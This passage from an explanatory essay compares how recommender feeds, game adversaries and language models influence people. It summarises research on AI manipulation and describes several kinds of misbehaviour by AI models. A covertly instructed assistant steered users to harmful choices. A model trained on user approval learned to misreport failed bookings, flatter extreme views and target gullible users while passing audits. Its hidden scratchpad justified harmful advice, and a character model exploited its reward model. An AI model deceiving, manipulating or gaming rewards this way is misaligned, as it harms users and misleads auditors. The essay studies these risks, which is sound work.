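Training for persuasion helped more. The same researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. The procedure works like a recommender, except that a language model writes the candidates during the conversation.

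Much of this influence is open argument, which Susser and colleagues would call persuasion. It comes closer to manipulation when a model convinces people with claims they have no way of knowing are false.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of deliberately covert influence. The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, about either purchases or personal problems such as conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics.

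With personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the assistant with a hidden goal, 41.5% after talking to the one that also had tactics, and 12.8% after talking to the helpful one. With purchases, the rate was around 60% for both manipulative assistants, while for the helpful assistant the paper gives 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results. Its reported effect size matches the lower figure.

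The tactics did not increase switching, but they may have made people more suspicious. In the purchasing decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Large majorities still called both assistants helpful.

Nobody's money or relationships were at risk, so people may have accepted advice they would have checked in real life. The researchers also wrote the hidden goal themselves, so the trial shows that a language model can manipulate people when someone instructs it to, but not that training would give a model such a goal.

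### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to manipulate without being told to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model to make the approved replies more likely and repeated the cycle, much as a platform retrains its feed on new clicks.

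The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users to act on desires such as taking drugs, because they approved of replies that supported them.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The users could not see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and gave better ratings afterwards.
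- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

The false booking confirmations resemble the robot hand's trick, since both earned approval by exploiting what the rater couldn't see.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups.

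The remedies had mixed results. Mixing in safety-training data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, asking in one reply, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

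None of this required long-term planning, since the training covered only one or two exchanges. Attempts to optimize over as many as ten exchanges were too unstable to produce more harm. The model is therefore closer to a myopic ranker than to the recommender that learned to polarize its users.

Like the feed simulations, the experiment relied on simulated users that the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people give feedback this way. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found similar but less harmful effects with human evaluators.

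*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, a 2026 follow-up, considers what happens when a model cannot tell users apart. It describes the targeting found by Williams and colleagues as dependent on visible traits, and cites a theoretical result that preference learning optimizes an average over types of user when it can't observe the type. Under those conditions, a model might become somewhat too agreeable with everybody, which would harm more people but be easier to detect.

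Evidence also comes from real products. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. The paper describes such flattery as a predictable result of rewarding approval. It also cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' increasingly detached beliefs, even when the users expressed fear or doubt. These reports cannot establish how often this happens or whether the chatbots caused the beliefs.

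### Comparing the channels

The table sets conversation beside the channels from earlier sections.

| | Feed | Reward timing | Movement | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system controls | Which existing items people see, and in what order | When a choice earns a reward | Its own position and the objects it moves | Every word of its replies |
| What it can target | Beliefs, feelings and habits that its catalogue touches on | Choices whose rewards it controls | Actions in a shared space | Any belief or action that words can describe |
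| Data for learning the skill | Logs of users' reactions | Records of 484 people, for one game | Recorded driving, or 25 recorded games | General text, with feedback from people as an optional addition |
| Measured effect | Opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations in one experiment; several others found nothing | People chose the target 70% of the time, against an expected 50% | Simulator drivers slowed down, changed lanes or crossed first | Opinions moved by 12.9 points out of 100 |
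| Persistence | Unknown after the experiments ended, though new follows may prolong it | Not measured after the game | Faded over repeated encounters with a simple planner | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Record for an auditor | Items shown, and their scores if the company keeps them | Rewards given and withheld | Positions over time | A transcript |

We can't rank the channels by their measured effects, because one is a shift in a combined index of political opinions, another is a count of choices between two squares, and the third is agreement with a single statement just after someone has argued for it.

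The systems also had different goals. The models in the persuasion experiments were meant to move people towards a particular position, while X's ranker predicts reactions. The ranker's effect on opinions could therefore be small either because selecting posts is a weak way to change opinions or because the ranker wasn't designed to change them. Exposure also ranged from 14 minutes of conversation to seven weeks of a feed.

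A fair test would have every system try to change the same opinion and would measure the same outcome in similar people. One group could talk to a model, a second could read a fixed message, and a third could use a feed whose algorithm was trained to shift that opinion by selecting posts people had written. The researchers would need to survey everyone again months later. The *Science* study included the first two groups but had no feed.

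### What words make possible

A language model can introduce a claim that nobody has written before. If a user is planning a trip to New York, it can invent a concern about her hotel, dates or travelling companion. A feed could raise that concern only if a suitable post already existed, and the adversary in the game with two squares could not express it.

The model can also respond when she resists. If she says she has already checked the weather, it can move on to the cost. Within a conversation, this makes it harder for her to settle a question by finding one good answer. Experiments have not yet shown how much this ability matters compared with the number of claims.

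A language model can also influence people without a stock of content or control over what happens to them. In the donation experiment, a model increased donations without offering anyone a reward for giving. By contrast, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could influence people only because it decided which choices were rewarded, and the self-driving car had to be on the same road as the driver.

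The strongest evidence that language makes a difference is the range of tasks that one model can handle. The same language models argued about hundreds of political issues, and Sabour and colleagues needed only an instruction to make one pursue a hidden goal. By contrast, each laboratory adversary worked in one small game and needed records of people playing it. One adversary built to exploit people lost most of its effect against a different kind of learner. Training on general text seems to give language models a skill that other systems have to learn separately for each task.

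### What does not depend on words

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate because its reward came from people it could influence. A recommender trained on clicks and a robot hand trained on human ratings also get their reward from people they can influence. The incentive to manipulate doesn't depend on language, but language gave the chatbot more ways to earn approval.

Feeds may also have more influence in total, even if each encounter has less. Suppose a chatbot moves 100,000 people by 13 points, while a feed moves 50 million people by half a point. The feed has caused about 19 times as much change. It can also act on the same people every day, whereas the effect of one conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than how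 persuasive it is. They also paid their participants to discuss politics, and people may rarely choose to do so for 14 minutes without payment.

This advantage of feeds may shrink, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some return many times. Nobody has established whether repeated conversations produce a larger or longer-lasting change than a single one.

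The last argument is that manipulation is easier to detect when it uses language. An auditor can read the transcript of a conversation and find a false claim or an attempt to make someone feel guilty. In a feed, each post may be accurate and harmless, so to learn how the ranking influenced someone, the auditor would also need to know which posts it left out and how it scored them all. Similarly, an audit of reward timing would need a record that includes the rewards a player never saw.

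But a transcript helps only if an auditor can obtain it and recognize the manipulation in it. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, because the conversations often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. A company could give similar reasons for withholding its own transcripts. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, an auditor who samples 100 users at random has a 13% chance of missing all the manipulated ones. Williams and colleagues trained a model on a population in which 2% of users were susceptible, and it scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

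Written reasoning can also mislead an auditor. When the researchers had a manipulative model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user. A click log contains no false justifications like these, but an auditor also can't read in it why the system acted as it did.

### Advertisements written to attract clicks

Some deployed systems compose text and learn from engagement, so the division between feeds and language models no longer fits them. One is AdLlama, a Meta language model that rewrites advertisements for Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the company trained it:

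1. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their text, and recorded which version had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click.
2. They trained a reward model to predict which of two texts would do better.
3. They used reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for excessive length.

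In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those with a model that only imitated good advertisements. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, but the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%. Those with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text.

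An advertiser still chooses up to five versions and can edit or reject the model's suggestions. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The language model thus expands the catalogue from which the delivery system selects. This weakens one of the main limits on a feed, because the model can write an advertisement that answers a common doubt about a product when no existing one does.

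Another paper states the goal of such training as a formula. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) looks for the model settings θ that maximize

E[ctr(y) − ctr(y_hu)]

Here y is the model's text for an item, y_hu is a person's text for the same item, and ctr is the click-through rate. Subtracting the human text's rate provides a useful baseline but doesn't change which generated text scores highest for a given item, because the model cannot affect that rate. The formula leaves out accuracy and whether readers are glad they clicked. A feed ranked by clicks leaves out the same things, but this system can also write the text that attracts the clicks.

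### Characters designed to keep people talking

Meta lets users create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A language model writes each reply and can add a generated picture. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model, which they optimized for engagement.

A reward model learned from people's comparisons, as with the robot hand, but here paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. The engineers also predicted how real users would react, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They considered these signals too noisy for the main reward, but used two of them, continuing and giving a thumbs up, to select training examples.

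Meta tested eight versions on real users for seven days each. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which people used the characters, and depth, the average amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth would also rise if a version put off casual users and kept the most devoted ones, but the increase in breadth makes that explanation less likely for the successful versions.

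Version 12 was the exception. In conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign. This helps the company avoid replies that score well without engaging users, but it doesn't protect users from engaging replies that make it harder to leave than they would like.

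The training is based only on the next reply, but the seven-day tests can reward slower effects, as product tests of feeds can. A version might win because people felt lonely when they stopped talking to it, or because they enjoyed the conversations more. Asking users whether they were glad of the time they spent would help the company distinguish these reasons.
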